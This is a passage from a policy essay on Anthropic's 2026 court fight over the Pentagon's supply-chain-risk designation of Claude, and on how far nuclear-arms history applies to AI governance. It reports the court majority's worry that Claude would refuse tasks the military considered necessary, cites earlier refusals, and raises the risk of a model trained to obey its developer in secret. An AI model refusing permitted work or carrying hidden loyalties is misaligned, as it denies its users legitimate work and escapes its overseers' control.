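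The courts could reverse the government's decision, but they disagreed with one another, partly because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first designation and on the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who emailed Amodei about a possible contract two days after writing it, saying "we are very close here". Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government no longer claimed otherwise. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

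Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, even though the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on the company's control over training and on earlier refusals by Claude, which Anthropic had since resolved. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest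 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the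 full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

As of late November 2026, the court had not decided. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department. The September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

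The majority's concern has some basis, because a company that can train a model to refuse some orders could also train it to obey the company in secret, which is the hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could test each model and buy from someone else. Henderson's distinction between open restrictions and sabotage is therefore sensible. It would also protect companies that build models to refuse to help with a coup, whereas the majority's reading would let a president penalise them for it.

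The two forbidden uses, autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, both matter because they would make it less important whether soldiers refuse to fire or officials refuse to spy. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth is the right person to decide whether the country should accept that. Congress could pass laws that limit every supplier and every president, and a company would then not need to write those limits into its contracts.

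### How far nuclear history transfers

Much of the evidence about scientists and leaders comes from nuclear weapons, so its relevance to AI depends on how similar the two technologies are. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In these works, the comparison is usually justified by the scale of possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic importance of both technologies. The works also describe large differences. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor. No event has yet produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed Hiroshima.

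Hatz argues that the comparison is useful anyway, because several of its uses do not require the two technologies to be much alike:

- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction to AI, suggesting that rival powers could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to disable each other's AI systems.
- It shows what to avoid. Ord concluded from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that researchers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will later give them time.
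- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

Hatz included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, which probably left out some critics of comparing the two fields. That makes her conclusion that scholars find the comparison useful less surprising. But her distinction between borrowing a policy and learning from its failure is sound.

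Methods of nuclear control apply only partly to AI. Several authors want governments to track advanced computer chips as they track uranium, because few companies can make the chips. Baker thinks this could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as past arms agreements, if governments prepare early. But chips give off no radiation, and controls on them are much less effective once somebody has copied a model's weights. War on the Rocks also notes that nuclear states keep their weapons locked away, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

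The evidence about advice probably transfers to AI better than the evidence about authority. The evidence about advice concerns how officials treat people who ask them to give up an advantage, and that depends little on physics. Authority differs in AI because some scientists own part of the companies that build the technology, and their main difficulty is with competitors.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be timing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They argue that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Reaching that point took more than 20 years, during which the Cuban Missile Crisis occurred. If AI advances as quickly as many of its builders expect, governments will have much less time to reach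 a similar agreement.
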